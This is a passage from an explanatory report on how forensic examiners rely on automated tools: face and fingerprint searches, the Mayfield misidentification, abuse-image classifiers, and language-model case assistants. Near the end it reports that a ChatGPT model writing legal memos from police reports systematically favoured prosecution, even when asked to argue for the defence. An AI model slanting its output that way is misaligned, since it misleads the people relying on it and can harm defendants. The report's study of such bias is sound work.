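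The reviewer's agreement is weaker evidence at the strict threshold, though. In the same test, a verdict of "same person" had a likelihood ratio of about 8 for pairs at the lower threshold and about 3 for pairs at the strict one. An agency that uses a very strict threshold gets most of its protection from the software and should not treat the reviewer's agreement as strong independent confirmation.

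### Passport officers and their candidate lists

Police searches usually give people a list of faces to examine instead of a single pair. White, Dunn and colleagues published a well-known test of that task in 2015, *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, which reported how Australian passport staff performed on lists from the kind of software they used at work.

The software searched more than a million passport photographs for each applicant and returned a list of the eight most similar faces. In half the lists, the researchers replaced the lowest-scoring face with an earlier photograph of the applicant. They shuffled every list so that a face's position would not reveal the answer. Participants had 18 seconds to pick out the applicant or decide that the applicant was absent.

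| Group | Number of people | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport officers with limited training | 24 | 48.1% |
| Facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Someone who answered "not there" every time would have been right on 50% of the lists, though they would never have caught a fraudulent applicant. The comparison shows how often the lookalikes misled people. The passport officers checked about 60 lists a day in their jobs but did no better than people without training. Years of employment made no detectable difference either. Individual scores ranged from 20% to 85%.

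The facial examiners' advantage came from making fewer wrong selections. When the applicant was on the list, they were less likely than the other groups to choose somebody else, but just as likely to say the applicant was not there. In a police search, this kind of expertise would protect innocent lookalikes more than it would help find the culprit. However, White and colleagues tested only seven examiners and could not tell whether training, feedback from co-workers or natural ability made them better.

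White and colleagues compared their results with an older experiment, in which people chose the lookalikes from a much smaller collection and error rates were about 30%. Part of the difference was due to the passport photographs, which were often taken years apart, making applicants harder to recognise. But ageing affected accuracy only when the applicant was on the list, so it cannot explain the many errors when the applicant was absent. White and colleagues attribute those to the software's ability to find close lookalikes among millions of people.

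The software in this test predates modern neural networks. White and colleagues' rule of thumb is out of date. They suggested halving the software's benchmark accuracy to estimate how well software and staff would perform together. Current programs find the right person much more often, but the strangers they return also look more like that person. In Clothier and colleagues' 2024 tests, according to Argueta and colleagues, participants using the newer programs' lists made fewer correct selections when the right person was listed and fewer correct rejections when that person was absent. Those participants were novices, so trained examiners' accuracy may fall less.

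Better software can still improve the overall result when the culprit is in the gallery. For example, if an old program lists the culprit in 80% of searches and people recognise 60% of the culprits listed, together they find 48%. If a new program lists 98% but people recognise only 55% of those, they find about 54%. When the culprit is not in the gallery, better software lists more convincing strangers, with no such gain to offset them.

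### Four experts and the wrong man

The best-known case of examiners failing to catch a lookalike suggested by software involved a fingerprint. In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and asked other countries for help through Interpol. The FBI searched its database and got 20 candidates, including Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon.

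According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), an FBI examiner identified Mayfield as the source of the mark, a second examiner verified the identification, and a unit chief reviewed it and agreed. After the FBI arrested Mayfield, a court-appointed expert chosen by his own lawyers also agreed. All four were wrong; Spanish police traced the mark to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud, and Mayfield was released after two weeks.

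The Justice Department's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General, compared the mark with both men's prints. The first examiner had charted 15 minutiae that the mark seemed to share with Mayfield's print. Other FBI examiners later used 10 of those 15 to identify Daoud. Those 10 were real features of the mark, and both men's fingers had ridge details in roughly the same places, separated by the same number of ridges. The court-appointed expert, Kenneth Moses, had never seen or read about impressions from two different people that shared even eight minutiae. Many American laboratories were comfortable identifying someone from eight.

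The other five features matched nothing on Daoud's finger. They were in blurred or ambiguous parts of the mark, and none was among the seven features that the examiner had encoded before the search. The Inspector General concluded that the examiners had reasoned backwards, finding details in the mark because they had seen them in Mayfield's print. The Dutch rule guards against this by making examiners lock their analysis before they see the print. The rule would not have removed the 10 real similarities, but the Inspector General thought that the visible differences between the mark and Mayfield's print should have prevented the identification.

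The Inspector General noted that a search of the database, which held prints from more than 47 million people, was far more likely than an ordinary investigation to turn up a misleadingly similar print from the wrong person. Ken Smith, an examiner who spent 14 years on a board that investigated complaints about certified examiners, told the Inspector General of 25 to 30 mistaken identifications, all but one of which involved a candidate from a computer search. Smith's count is consistent with the Inspector General's view, but it does not give an error rate, because nobody knows how many correct identifications came from searches over the same period.

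Investigators disagreed about why verification failed. An international panel of fingerprint experts convened by the FBI thought that knowing the first examiner's conclusion had "tainted" the second examiner and the unit chief. The panel also blamed the power of the computer match and the pressure of a high-profile case. The Inspector General considered the verifiers' lack of independence a risk for future cases but did not find enough evidence that it caused this error, and rejected excessive faith in the search software as a cause.

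The Mayfield case is better evidence of how persuasive a close non-match can be than of automation bias. The agreement of four experts was also weaker evidence than it seemed, because none of them worked blind and all looked at the same misleading pair. Blind examiners can also be misled by the same pair. If one examiner in ten would wrongly accept it, four blind examiners will all accept it about once in 10,000 times, but if one in two would, all four will accept it once in 16 times.

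The FBI had a chance to catch the mistake on 13 April, more than three weeks before the arrest, when the Spanish police reported a negative result from their own comparison. The Inspector General lists the laboratory's failure to re-examine the mark after that report among the main causes of the error.

### How often do close non-matches fool examiners?

Two prints as similar as Mayfield's and Daoud's are rare, but researchers have tested examiners on other close non-matches. Eldridge, De Donno and colleagues (2022) summarise the results in *Coping with Close Non-Matches in Latent Print Comparison (re-)Training*. In a 2012 study, 158 experts examined five cases with close non-matches from a database of about 600 million fingerprint images, and the false positive rate was 2.2%. In 2013, 11 of the 124 examiners who saw one pair (8.9%) wrongly called it a match. Other researchers later gave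 that pair to 29 experienced examiners, and three (10.3%) made the same mistake.

Koehler and Liu then included the pair from the earlier studies, along with a new pair, in a mandatory proficiency test for 125 Chinese fingerprint agencies. Duke Law's *Fingerprint error rate on close non matches* (2020) reports that 17 of 107 responses (15.9%) on the earlier pair were false identifications, as were 27 of 96 (28.1%) on the new pair.

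At a false alarm rate of 28.1%, an identification has a likelihood ratio of at most about 3.6 (1 ÷ 0.281), even if examiners never miss a true match. At 15.9%, the limit is about 6.3. A court that hears the word "identification" will expect much stronger evidence. These rates apply only to comparisons as difficult as the two in the test, but an examiner looking at a close non-match may not know it.

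A newer American study is much more reassuring. Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions*, gave 156 examiners prints that came from searches of the FBI's current database. Each examiner received 80 pairs of prints from different sources and 20 from the same source, without knowing the proportions. Only 0.2% of the responses to the different-source pairs were false identifications. The researchers found no evidence that false identifications had increased since a similar FBI study in 2009, even though the database is larger than the one searched in the Mayfield case and returns closer lookalikes.

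To and Cuellar (2026) report in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025* that the examiners gave 11,394 responses to 151 non-mated pairs, or about 75 per pair. No two examiners wrongly identified the same pair. At most about one examiner in 75 was therefore wrong about any given pair, while more than one in four were wrong about the new pair in the Chinese test.

The choice of pairs probably explains much of this difference. One of the two Chinese pairs was already known to fool people, whereas the American study used a broad range of search results. American examiners could also avoid a difficult decision, and in about 30% of their responses to non-mated pairs they answered "inconclusive" or said the mark had no value for comparison. The Chinese examiners came from different agencies and had different training, which may also have affected the results.

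Hicklin and colleagues suggest that agencies' precautions for database searches may be working. That is possible, but an overall error rate cannot show whether the precautions are the reason for it. It is also a poor guide to any one examiner's accuracy, because a single participant made more than half of the approximately 23 false identifications behind the 0.2% rate.

Examiners have had little opportunity to practise on close non-matches because training and proficiency tests rarely include them. To give them more, Eldridge and colleagues built a library of about 5,500 marks from 100 donors, so that the true source of each mark is certain. Police agencies searched their databases for these fingers and palms and added the closest wrong candidates they could find. Experts also listed areas of skin they expected to produce lookalikes, such as places where many ridges end in the same direction.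 Examiners would have reason to be more cautious with a mark from one of these areas.

### When the examiner misses the true source

Examiners reject correct candidates far more often than they accept wrong ones. Gibb and Riemen quote rates of 7.5% for wrong rejections and 0.1% for wrong acceptances, from the 2009 study, which the FBI ran with the research organisation Noblis. Only five examiners made a false identification, but 85% of all examiners in the study wrongly excluded at least one true source. A second, independent examination would have caught every false identification and most of the false exclusions.

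In Hicklin and colleagues' newer study, 4.2% of responses to mated pairs were false exclusions, or 5.0% if marks that examiners judged to have no value are left out. Examiners also missed true matches without making a formal error, because they called 17.5% of the mated pairs inconclusive and judged the marks in another 15.8% to have no value. They identified the true source in 62.6% of the mated pairs. Some of the remaining marks may not have held enough detail for a sound identification.

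Different examiners repeated 15% of the false exclusions but none of the false identifications. This suggests that some true matches look wrong to many people, perhaps because of distortion, so a second examiner is less help with those.

### When the right person never reaches the list

An examiner cannot recognise a candidate the software did not return. Tests in which examiners are given a pair of prints do not cover this kind of failure, but blind tests in a working laboratory can. CSAFE's *Latent Print Quality in Blind Proficiency Testing* (2021) reports the results of two years of blind testing at the Houston Forensic Science Center, where the quality division included 376 prints in 144 test cases made to look like ordinary casework.

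The examiners made no false identifications, but when a print's source was in the database, they concluded 41% of the time that it had no match. The prints that an image-quality program rated worst led to the most misses.

| Print quality | Correct | Source missed | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Good" (133 prints) | 67.7% | 27.8% | 4.5% |
| "Bad" (114 prints) | 54.4% | 43.0% | 2.6% |
| "Ugly" (126 prints) | 31.0% | 52.4% | 16.7% |

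These percentages correspond to about 152 missed sources. The search had returned the right candidate in only two of those cases. In the other 150 or so, the examiner never saw the correct source, which fits the finding that it was in the top ten results only 41.7% of the time.

Perfect examiners would therefore have found only two more sources, while better searches could have found many more. Examiners share responsibility with the software for the searches that missed a source, because they decide whether a mark is fit to search and may edit its encoding.

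Examiners can search again, but only if they suspect that the first search failed. Gibb and Riemen explain that examiners often make several copies of a mark and encode each one differently, for example by limiting the search to one part of a large palm mark. This gives the software several maps to compare, which can help when the print on file is poor because the person had a burn, a cut or a bandaged finger when police recorded it.

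Small improvements in the software can also matter more than they seem to. In an example from Gibb and Riemen, an agency searches 10,000 marks a year, so a difference of three percentage points in the system's accuracy means 300 more people found or missed.

### Reviewing in sequence or judging independently

An examiner who reviews only the matches the software declared can remove false matches but cannot recover true ones that the software rejected. Another approach is to have the software and the examiner judge every pair independently, then combine their answers.

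Suppose the software and the examiner each rate pairs of photographs from −3 (certainly different people) to +3 (certainly the same person), and their ratings are averaged. For two lookalikes, the software gives +1 and the examiner, who has noticed a difference in the ears, gives −2. The average is −0.5, so the combined answer is "different". For two photographs of one person taken 20 years apart, the software gives −1 and the examiner gives +3. The average is +1, so the combined answer is "same". In a sequential review, the examiner would never have seen the second pair.

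Phillips and colleagues tested this approach with forensic face examiners in 2018. Combining one examiner's ratings with those of the best algorithm gave perfect accuracy on their test, according to UNSW's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (2018), an article by one of the researchers. This was more accurate than the examiner or the algorithm alone, and more accurate than combining two examiners. Two examiners tend to find the same pairs difficult, while an algorithm is more likely to make different mistakes.

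Signal detection theory shows why that matters. If two judges have sensitivities d₁ and d₂, and r is the correlation between their errors, the sensitivity of their average is

d′ = (d₁ + d₂) ÷ √(2(1 + r)).

This assumes both sets of ratings have the same spread. Two judges who each have a d′ of 2 reach about 2.8 together if their errors are unrelated (r = 0), reach 2.3 if r is 0.5, and gain nothing if they always make the same errors (r = 1). Averaging in a much weaker judge can make the result worse than the stronger judge's alone. If the software has a d′ of 3, the person has a d′ of 1, and their errors are unrelated, a simple average of their ratings has a d′ of about 2.8, which is below the software alone. Giving the software three times as much weight would raise this to about 3.2.

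In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments on people working with AI, Vaccaro and colleagues found that the combination did worse, on average, than the better of the two partners alone. It tended to do better than either partner when the people were better than the AI at the task, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Combinations also tended to do worse than the better partner on decision-making tasks. Current face programs outperform most people on good photographs, so an agency should not assume that adding a reviewer will raise overall accuracy. It may still want one to reduce false matches, even if the reviewer also rejects some true ones.

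Face-matching experiments have found the same pattern. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching*, showed people the decisions of a simulated face recognition system. Seeing these decisions made people more accurate, but never as accurate as the system alone. In one version, the system made mistakes only on pairs of faces that more than 89% of people judged correctly without help. Participants often failed to correct even those mistakes (automation bias), and they overruled many of the system's correct decisions (under-reliance).

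The 2018 result is also weaker evidence about false matches than it might seem. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* argues that the gains in such experiments probably came mainly from people correcting the software's missed matches. A person can easily see that a mask, an injury or poor lighting has made two photographs of the same face look different. False matches between strangers with very similar faces offer no such clue, and they are the mistakes that matter most for wrongful arrests.

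A search also limits how independent the two judgements can be. No examiner can rate 10 million faces, so the software must search first, and the examiner judges only the candidates it returns. An agency could ask the examiner to rate those candidates before seeing the software's scores, then combine the ratings with the scores. But every candidate is on the list because it scored highly, so the scores would add less than they did in Phillips and colleagues' test.

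## What changes when the evidence is digital files?

A fingerprint examiner starts with one mark, looks for the person who left it, and can stop once that person is found. A search of a seized computer may start with 100,000 files, and any number of them, or none, could be evidence. Finding 190 illegal images doesn't rule out another among the files that the sorting software did not flag.

Police use such software heavily to find images of child sexual abuse, partly to save time and partly to protect examiners, who may not have to see the images that the software handles correctly. *Wellbeing Among Police Personnel Investigating Online Child Sexual Abuse*, a review of research, identifies continuous exposure to this material as a major source of stress.

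### How software sorts a seized device

The simplest method is to look for files that police already know. The software calculates a hash for each file, a short string of characters derived from its contents, and checks it against a list of hashes from known files. Identical files have the same hash, and even a tiny change normally produces a completely different one. A match therefore almost certainly means that the two files are the same, which is much more than a face-search score can establish.

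British police use a national list, the Child Abuse Image Database (CAID), which holds millions of files according to the Home Office's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*. A comparable US list from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children has about 10 million entries. Forensic Magazine's *Using the NCMEC Hash Value List*, which promotes a product that includes the list, says the product can hide matching images so that examiners don't have to view them. In the Home Office's brochure *Child Abuse Image Database (CAID)* (2024), one British force says that a case with 10,000 images used to take up to three days to review and now takes an hour. This is a testimonial, but a large time saving is plausible when most of the illegal images are already on the list.

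Exact matching fails when a messaging app alters an image while sending it, because the hash changes. Security On Screen's *Cyacomb Launches ‘Similarity Matching’* reports that Cyacomb, which sells software for this problem, launched a tool that looks for similar images instead. Such a tool needs a similarity threshold, so it can find altered copies but may also match images that are merely alike.

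Neither method can find an image that is unlike anything on the list. This is a serious gap because a person who abuses a child and photographs it creates images that no police force has seen before. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which prosecutes most criminal cases in England and Wales, warns in *Indecent and Prohibited Images of Children* that an initial check may miss a device containing only such images. New AI-generated images are not on the list either. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse images online, assessed 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025, according to its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026).

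Classifiers are meant to fill this gap. Engineers train a program on images that people have labelled. The program then scores each new image by how closely it resembles the illegal ones and flags those above a threshold. Some classifiers also sort images by severity, and a workshop by Hall, Girard and Rutherford (2025) taught examiners to use models that suggest the likely age of the people shown. Gülen (2025) reports that the US Department of Homeland Security uses another kind to separate AI-generated images from those of real victims. If the software labels a real child's picture as artificial, investigators looking for children in danger may put it aside.

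Messages and documents usually need ranking because relevance is a matter of degree. Software can order them by keywords or similarity of meaning, and an examiner reads from the top. Researchers often measure rankings by average precision. For each relevant item, they calculate the share of items at or above its position that are relevant, then average those shares. *From Weapons to Events* (2026) uses this measure, averaged over many searches, for software that finds pictures of a particular type of knife. Some of its test images come from knife-crime investigations, and the researchers can add about 125,000 distracting images to make the search harder.

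Average precision barely changes when the last relevant item moves from far down a ranking to much further down. Suppose four messages matter in a case, and the software puts three of them at ranks 1, 2 and 3. If the fourth is at rank 100, average precision is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.04) ÷ 4, or 0.76. If it is at rank 10,000, average precision is 0.75. An examiner who reads the first 200 messages would find the fourth relevant message in the first ranking but miss it in the second.

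Software can also queue whole devices for examination. Police may run a quick check, called triage, at the scene of an arrest to decide which phones and computers need a full examination. If triage misses evidence on a device, every file on that device can be left out of the queue.

### Who decides that an image is illegal?

In England and Wales, the court decides whether an image is indecent and the jury decides whether the person in it is under 18, according to the CPS. Expert evidence on age is inadmissible because the courts consider age a question that doesn't need an expert. A program's age estimate can help police sort files, but it doesn't settle the person's age in court.

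In practice, the examiner's decision about an image is usually decisive. The examiner decides whether the image shows a child and is indecent, and places it in one of three categories, with Category A the most serious. Officers then describe three examples from each category, and a prosecutor uses those descriptions to decide on charges. The CPS tells prosecutors not to look at the images unless it is strictly necessary, and a judge should not normally need to see them either. Defendants more often deny possessing or making the images than dispute what they show, so the examiner may be the last person to look at them.

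Once three separate police forces have given an image the same grade, CAID, the British list, stores it as "trusted", and later investigators can reuse the grade without anyone in their case viewing the file. People made the judgement in earlier cases, and the software only recognises the file, though the process resembles full automation. A mistaken grade could then carry over to every later case involving that image. *Understanding the Child Abuse Image Database (CAID) & Grading*, a page by a London defence firm, calls the grading "far from fool-proof", though the firm has an interest in persuading clients to challenge it. The three forces' agreement would also protect less against mistakes if the second and third could see the first one's grade.

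People agree more closely on the category of a file than on the age of the person shown in it. In *The challenges of identifying and classifying child sexual exploitation material* (Kloess, Woodhams and Hamilton-Giachritsis, 2021), five analysts from a British police force graded 100 files without discussing them. Agreement on the category was almost perfect, at 0.91 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The highest and lowest age estimates for the same image were typically four to five years apart, and 14 years apart for one image taken from a confusing angle.

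The result for categories offers limited reassurance, because all the images came from cases that had ended in convictions and the analysts gave nearly every image a category. The study therefore measured how people grade illegal images but could not measure how well they separate them from legal ones. Most of the children were also young, with average age estimates between 4 and 8 years. In interviews, the analysts said that people aged about 16 to 20 are the hardest to judge, and that boys and children who are not white are harder to age than white girls.

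An earlier study by Kloess's group, *The Challenges of Identifying and Classifying Child Sexual Abuse Material*, did test the boundary between legal and illegal images. Pairs of law-enforcement staff judged between 1,212 and 2,233 of the same images and agreed on 87% to 95% of them. The study concludes that agreement did not always reach an acceptable level. High percentages can be misleading. If two people each labelled a random 5% of images illegal, they would still agree on about 90%, because both would call most images legal.

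These disagreements affect the software too. Engineers use people's labels to train and test a classifier, so a claim that it finds 95% of illegal images means 95% of the images that somebody labelled illegal. Other examiners might have labelled images of older teenagers differently, which could have changed that figure.

### The files nobody opens

Suppose a seized computer holds 100,000 images, 200 of them illegal. A classifier flags 95% of the illegal images and 2% of the legal ones.

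| | Illegal | Legal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 190 | 1,996 | 2,186 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 97,804 | 97,814 |
| Total | 200 | 99,800 | 100,000 |

The examiner has to open 2,186 files instead of 100,000. Only 8.7% of those are illegal, so the examiner will reject more than ten flags for each one accepted. On a computer with no illegal images, the same classifier would flag about 2,000 files, so the examiner can infer little about the owner from the number of flags.

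An examiner can correct a wrong flag by opening the file, but nothing points to the ten files that the classifier missed. If the examiner opens 1,000 unflagged files at random, the chance of finding at least one of the ten is about

1 − (1 − 1,000/97,814)¹⁰ = 0.098,

or roughly 10%. An even chance would require opening about 6,600 files, and a 95% chance about 25,000.

Finding no illegal images in the 1,000 files is also weak evidence that the classifier has worked. At the usual 95% confidence level, up to 0.3% of the unflagged files, or about 290 images, could still be illegal. In that case, the classifier would have found only about 40% of the illegal images on the computer.

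Lowering the threshold is a more efficient way to look for missed images than checking unflagged files at random. Suppose a lower threshold finds 99% of the illegal images but wrongly flags 10% of the other files. The examiner then has to open 10,178 files, 7,992 more than before, and finds eight more illegal images. That is one for every 1,000 extra files, compared with one for nearly 10,000 when checking at random. Nearly all the extra files are legal with either method, so protecting staff from distressing material is not a strong reason to skip these checks.

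Ten missing images may make little difference to a sentence because, as the CPS points out, a high volume of images is only one of 18 aggravating factors in the sentencing guideline. The missing images matter far more if they show a child whom the suspect is abusing. A classifier could find 95% of all the images and still miss many of these. If 180 of 200 images had circulated online and the suspect had made the other 20, the classifier could reach 95% by finding 175 of the first group and only 15 of the second. It would then have missed a quarter of the images most likely to lead police to a child in danger.

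Even without a classifier, police sometimes deliberately leave files unexamined. The CPS allows a streamlined procedure when a risk-assessment tool has helped investigators rate the suspect as a low risk to children, the investigation concerns known images, and police have checked all relevant devices against CAID. Once investigators have graded 250 Category A images, or 1,000 images if none are in Category A, prosecutors need not ask for more before deciding on charges, though investigators should still look for victims.

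Prosecutors who use this procedure should tell the court which files nobody has examined, how investigators selected the files, and whether they inspected a sample (a "dip check"). The court would also need to know the size of the sample, since finding nothing in 1,000 files supports a much weaker conclusion than finding nothing in 25,000.

### Asking a language model about the case

Language models can answer questions about case files or summarise them, which creates another way to miss evidence. Carneiro and colleagues built one such system, CHARLIE, at the Forensic Institute of the Civil Police in Brazil's Federal District. It extracts facts from large collections of forensic reports (Carneiro, Meirelles and colleagues, 2026, *CHARLIE*). The model runs on the institute's own computers, so no case material leaves the building.

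Suppose an analyst wants ten facts, such as the date, the place and the type of vehicle, from each of 2,000 accident reports.

1. CHARLIE splits the request into 20,000 separate questions, one for each fact in each report.
2. For each question, it retrieves up to 100 passages whose numerical representations most resemble that of the question. A second program reranks them and keeps the best 25.
3. The language model answers from those passages, or records that it has found no answer.
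4. The system puts the answer in a table with a link to the source document, checks the table for gaps and inconsistencies, and can run the process again if it finds a problem.
5. The model turns the completed table into a dataset or a summary, which an analyst reviews.

Carneiro and colleagues report two applications of CHARLIE. In one, the system extracted facts from about 2,000 traffic accident reports a year, and the institute used the results to map dangerous stretches of road. This work has supported four years of annual reports. In the other, the system searched for patterns in investigations of femicide (the killing of women because of their sex), such as the weapons used and the relationship between victim and offender.

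Both case studies are qualitative. They show that the system can produce useful datasets at this scale, but Carneiro and colleagues do not report how many of its answers were wrong, how many facts it missed, or how many mistakes the analysts corrected. They describe source links and human review as safeguards but do not test whether either catches errors. They acknowledge that the lack of controlled tests limits comparison with other methods and plan to add quantitative measures later.

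Source links should help most when the model gives a wrong answer, because the analyst can check the answer against the report. They help less when the model finds no answer. Carneiro and colleagues warn that this can happen even when the information is in the files, because the system failed to retrieve the right passage. With no passage to check, the analyst must search the whole report, much like an examiner looking for a missed image among the unflagged files.

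Review also takes time. If 1% of the 20,000 answers were wrong, the table would contain 200 errors. An analyst who spent 30 seconds checking each answer against its source would need about 167 hours. Carneiro and colleagues say that analysts review all outputs before official use, but reading a finished summary takes much less work than verifying every fact behind it.

How much an error matters depends on how the answers are used. A few wrong dates among 2,000 accidents will hardly change a map of dangerous roads, but one wrong date in a suspect's messages could destroy an alibi. The case studies concern patterns across many reports, so they offer little guidance on using the system to answer a question about one suspect.

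Other systems are closer to individual investigations but at an earlier stage. *Deep Reasoning and Large Context Windows* (2025) presents Hansken Copilot, a prototype assistant that runs locally, and reports a proof-of-concept experiment on a realistic but fictitious case. It proposes that such tools could also filter out legally privileged documents, such as messages between a suspect and a lawyer. *Scout* (2025) uses language models to find digital evidence quickly. It builds on earlier work that advised people to supervise ChatGPT heavily and proofread everything it produced.

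Proofreading may not catch a summary that favours one side. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, researchers gave a ChatGPT model real police reports of low-level offences and had it write more than 140,000 legal memos. It systematically recommended prosecution, even when the evidence was minimal, when the reports showed clear constitutional violations, or when the researchers asked it to take the defence's perspective. A memo can cite each fact accurately and still give too much weight to those that favour prosecution, so a reader who only checks the links could approve it.

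### What researchers have measured

Few studies from 2025 or 2026 measure how accurately digital examiners work with these tools or how much they rely on them. There is far more information about adoption and speed. Magnet Forensics, which sells forensic software, surveyed more than 360 investigators who worked in the private sector, not for the police. In that survey, 68% said they used AI in their investigations, up from 20% in 2024, according to Forensic Focus' *Magnet Forensics Shares The 2026 State Of Enterprise DFIR Report*.

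Workload figures also come mostly from companies that sell the tools. Cellebrite's *Managing CSAM Investigations at Scale* (2026) advertises a 60% cut in processing time with AI-assisted triage and automation, and 4.2 times as many cases closed per investigator after automated triage was introduced. Neither figure shows how many illegal files the faster process missed. A classifier that flags fewer files will usually let an examiner finish a case sooner, whether the files it leaves out are harmless images or evidence.

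When the Home Office introduced the British tool for grading severity, officers were expected to sort up to 2,000 images an hour instead of 200, according to Computer Weekly's *Home Office boosts tools to tackle online child abuse*. An examiner who works ten times faster may be confirming the software's grades at a glance, and whether that is so can't be judged from the number of images per hour.

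Other studies evaluate the software's output without testing its effect on people. In *AI as a decision support tool in forensic image analysis*, ten forensic experts rated what three chatbots wrote about 30 crime-scene images. The average score for overall reliability was 7.4 out of 10, and the lowest average, 7.1, was for identifying evidence. The models are now well out of date. More importantly, the ratings do not show whether an expert who read the chatbot's description first would overlook something it left out. Sudhakaran (2026) compared AI agents with human investigators in cybercrime scenarios and recommended combining the two, but that comparison does not show how a person behaves after seeing the AI's answer.

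The nearest relevant experiment on working examiners tested the influence of information about the case rather than software recommendations. Researchers at the University of Oslo gave 53 digital examiners from eight countries the same evidence file. They told some that the suspect had confessed or had a strong motive, and others that police believed she had been framed. According to Berney-Edwards's account in *Are Digital Forensics Experts prone to bias?*, the amount of evidence examiners found depended on what they had been told. A language model's summary might also affect what examiners find, but the experiment did not include one.

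Abuse-image classifiers lack independent tests partly because outside researchers cannot easily obtain the images. *Detecting sexually explicit content* (2024) explains that the images needed for training and testing are illegal to possess, so only authorised organisations can hold them, and that legal definitions vary between countries. A university can test face-search software on public photographs, but it cannot easily test abuse-image classifiers. Police forces could do so by hiding known illegal files among ordinary ones in training cases, much as the Houston laboratory did with fingerprints.

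### Where practitioners draw the line

At the 2026 American conference of DFRWS, a digital forensics research organisation, five practitioners led a session on when to trust AI. Casey, Jones and colleagues (2026) say AI is useful for generating leads, classifying documents and emails, and helping with computer code. They say it has "no business driving" some decisions, such as whether an image or video depicts a child. They also regard the examiner's duty to evaluate and validate results as "non-delegable", so an examiner cannot accept an output blindly or leave a lawyer or judge to work out whether it is reliable.

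Other practitioners set similar limits on AI. Brett Shavers accepts that it can speed up investigations but argues that it should not interpret evidence or shape conclusions, according to Forensic Focus' *Digital Forensics Round-Up, April 08 2026* (2026). He fears that biased prompts and plausible wording could make weak reasoning look strong enough to blame the wrong person. On the podcast Digital Forensics Now (2026), Heather Barnhart discussed a framework that lets AI help with tasks such as triage but keeps trained examiners responsible for decisions. These professional opinions draw more on experience than on measured error rates.

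Magnet Forensics' article *We’re holding AI to a standard to which we’ve never held humans* argues that critics are setting the bar too high, since investigations without AI have always contained errors too. The argument is fair, although the company has a commercial interest in it. An examiner who goes through 100,000 images will get tired and miss some. If that examiner would have missed 20 of the 200 illegal images in the example, a classifier that misses ten is an improvement, provided the examiner recognises nearly all of the 190 it flags.

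Examiners open every flagged file, so they can easily follow a rule that people must decide whether an image shows a child. For the other 97,814 files, the classifier's decision is usually final. Triage is widely accepted as a suitable job for AI, but an illegal image that triage misses is treated the same as one an examiner has viewed and judged legal.

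## Which designs reduce over-reliance?

Agencies can hide the software's ranking, delay it, explain it, or add people known to be innocent to its list of candidates. Each design could reduce the software's influence on examiners, but several may also cause examiners to miss more matches. Much of the evidence comes from studies of people who are not examiners.

### Hiding scores and shuffling candidates

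To keep examiners from following the software's ranking, an agency can remove the scores, put the candidates in random order, or do both. The Dutch police are considering both, but Gibb and Riemen say the idea needs more research, including on how it would affect examiners' results. For face searches, Stewart and Kukucka describe the same combination as the most cautious option. Removing the scores alone may achieve little for fingerprints, because the examiners in Dror and colleagues' study responded to a print's position in the list, not its score.

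Shuffling the candidate list discards useful information when the true match usually ranks first. Gibb and Riemen imagine a system that puts 95% of hits at rank 1. If the other 5% fall evenly across ranks 2 to 20, an examiner working down the ranked list reaches the true match after an average of 1.5 comparisons, compared with 10.5 on a shuffled list.

The total workload would rise less steeply, because an examiner must reject all 20 candidates whenever the true source is missing. In the laboratory imagined earlier, 1,000 searches put the true source at rank 1 in 400 cases, put it lower on the list in 60, and left it off in 540. If examiners stop at a match and otherwise finish the list, shuffling raises comparisons from about 11,900 to about 15,600, a 32% increase.

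A more serious problem is that examiners cannot safely cut a shuffled list short. In Gibb and Riemen's example, the first five candidates include about 96% of the true matches when the list is ranked, but only 25% when it is shuffled.

Shuffling the candidates could make examiners miss more matches. Suppose they miss 5% of the true matches in first place and 15% of those lower down. With 95% of matches in first place, they miss 5.5% overall. Shuffling moves most matches out of first place, so examiners who behaved as before would miss 14.5%. They might well become more careful, since they have no reason to lose interest after the first few candidates if they know the order is random. But a tired examiner may still look less closely at the 18th print than at the first.

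The case for shuffling is stronger for false identifications, because a lookalike would no longer gain credibility from being listed first. But shuffling does not make the faces easier to compare. The Australian passport officers described earlier worked from shuffled lists and still gave the wrong answer about half the time.

One compromise is to shuffle only a short list of the software's top candidates. With five candidates on the list, an examiner would need three comparisons on average to reach a listed match, and the list would include 96% of the matches.

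### Deciding before seeing the software's answer

Another option is to have examiners record their own judgement before they see the software's output, as in Swofford and Champod's level 2. Human-computer interaction researchers call this a form of cognitive forcing, because it makes people think about a problem before they can accept an answer.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three kinds of cognitive forcing on 199 people in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). One made people decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, one made them wait for it, and one showed it only on request. As a group, these designs reduced over-reliance more than showing the suggestion with a simple explanation. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. People who enjoy effortful thinking also benefited more than others.

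Deciding before seeing the software's recommendation takes an examiner longer and could encourage under-reliance, since people may defend an answer they have already recorded even when the software is right.

### Linear Sequential Unmasking-Expanded

Linear Sequential Unmasking-Expanded, or LSU-E, applies the same idea to all the information in a case. Dror and Kukucka proposed it in 2021 as an extension of an earlier method for disciplines that compare patterns. Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues (2022), in *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions*, turned it into a worksheet. Applied to a fingerprint search, the procedure would run as follows:

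1. A case manager lists each piece of information and where it came from.
2. The manager rates each item from 1 to 5 on three scales: biasing power (how strongly it could push the examiner towards a conclusion), subjectivity (how open it is to different interpretations) and irrelevance to the examiner's task.
3. The manager releases the items with low ratings first, and delays or withholds those with high ratings.
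4. The examiner analyses the mark alone and records what it shows.
5. A colleague searches the database and shuffles the candidates.
6. The examiner compares the mark with the shuffled candidates and records a conclusion.
7. The examiner sees the ranks and scores, and must document and justify any change to the conclusion.

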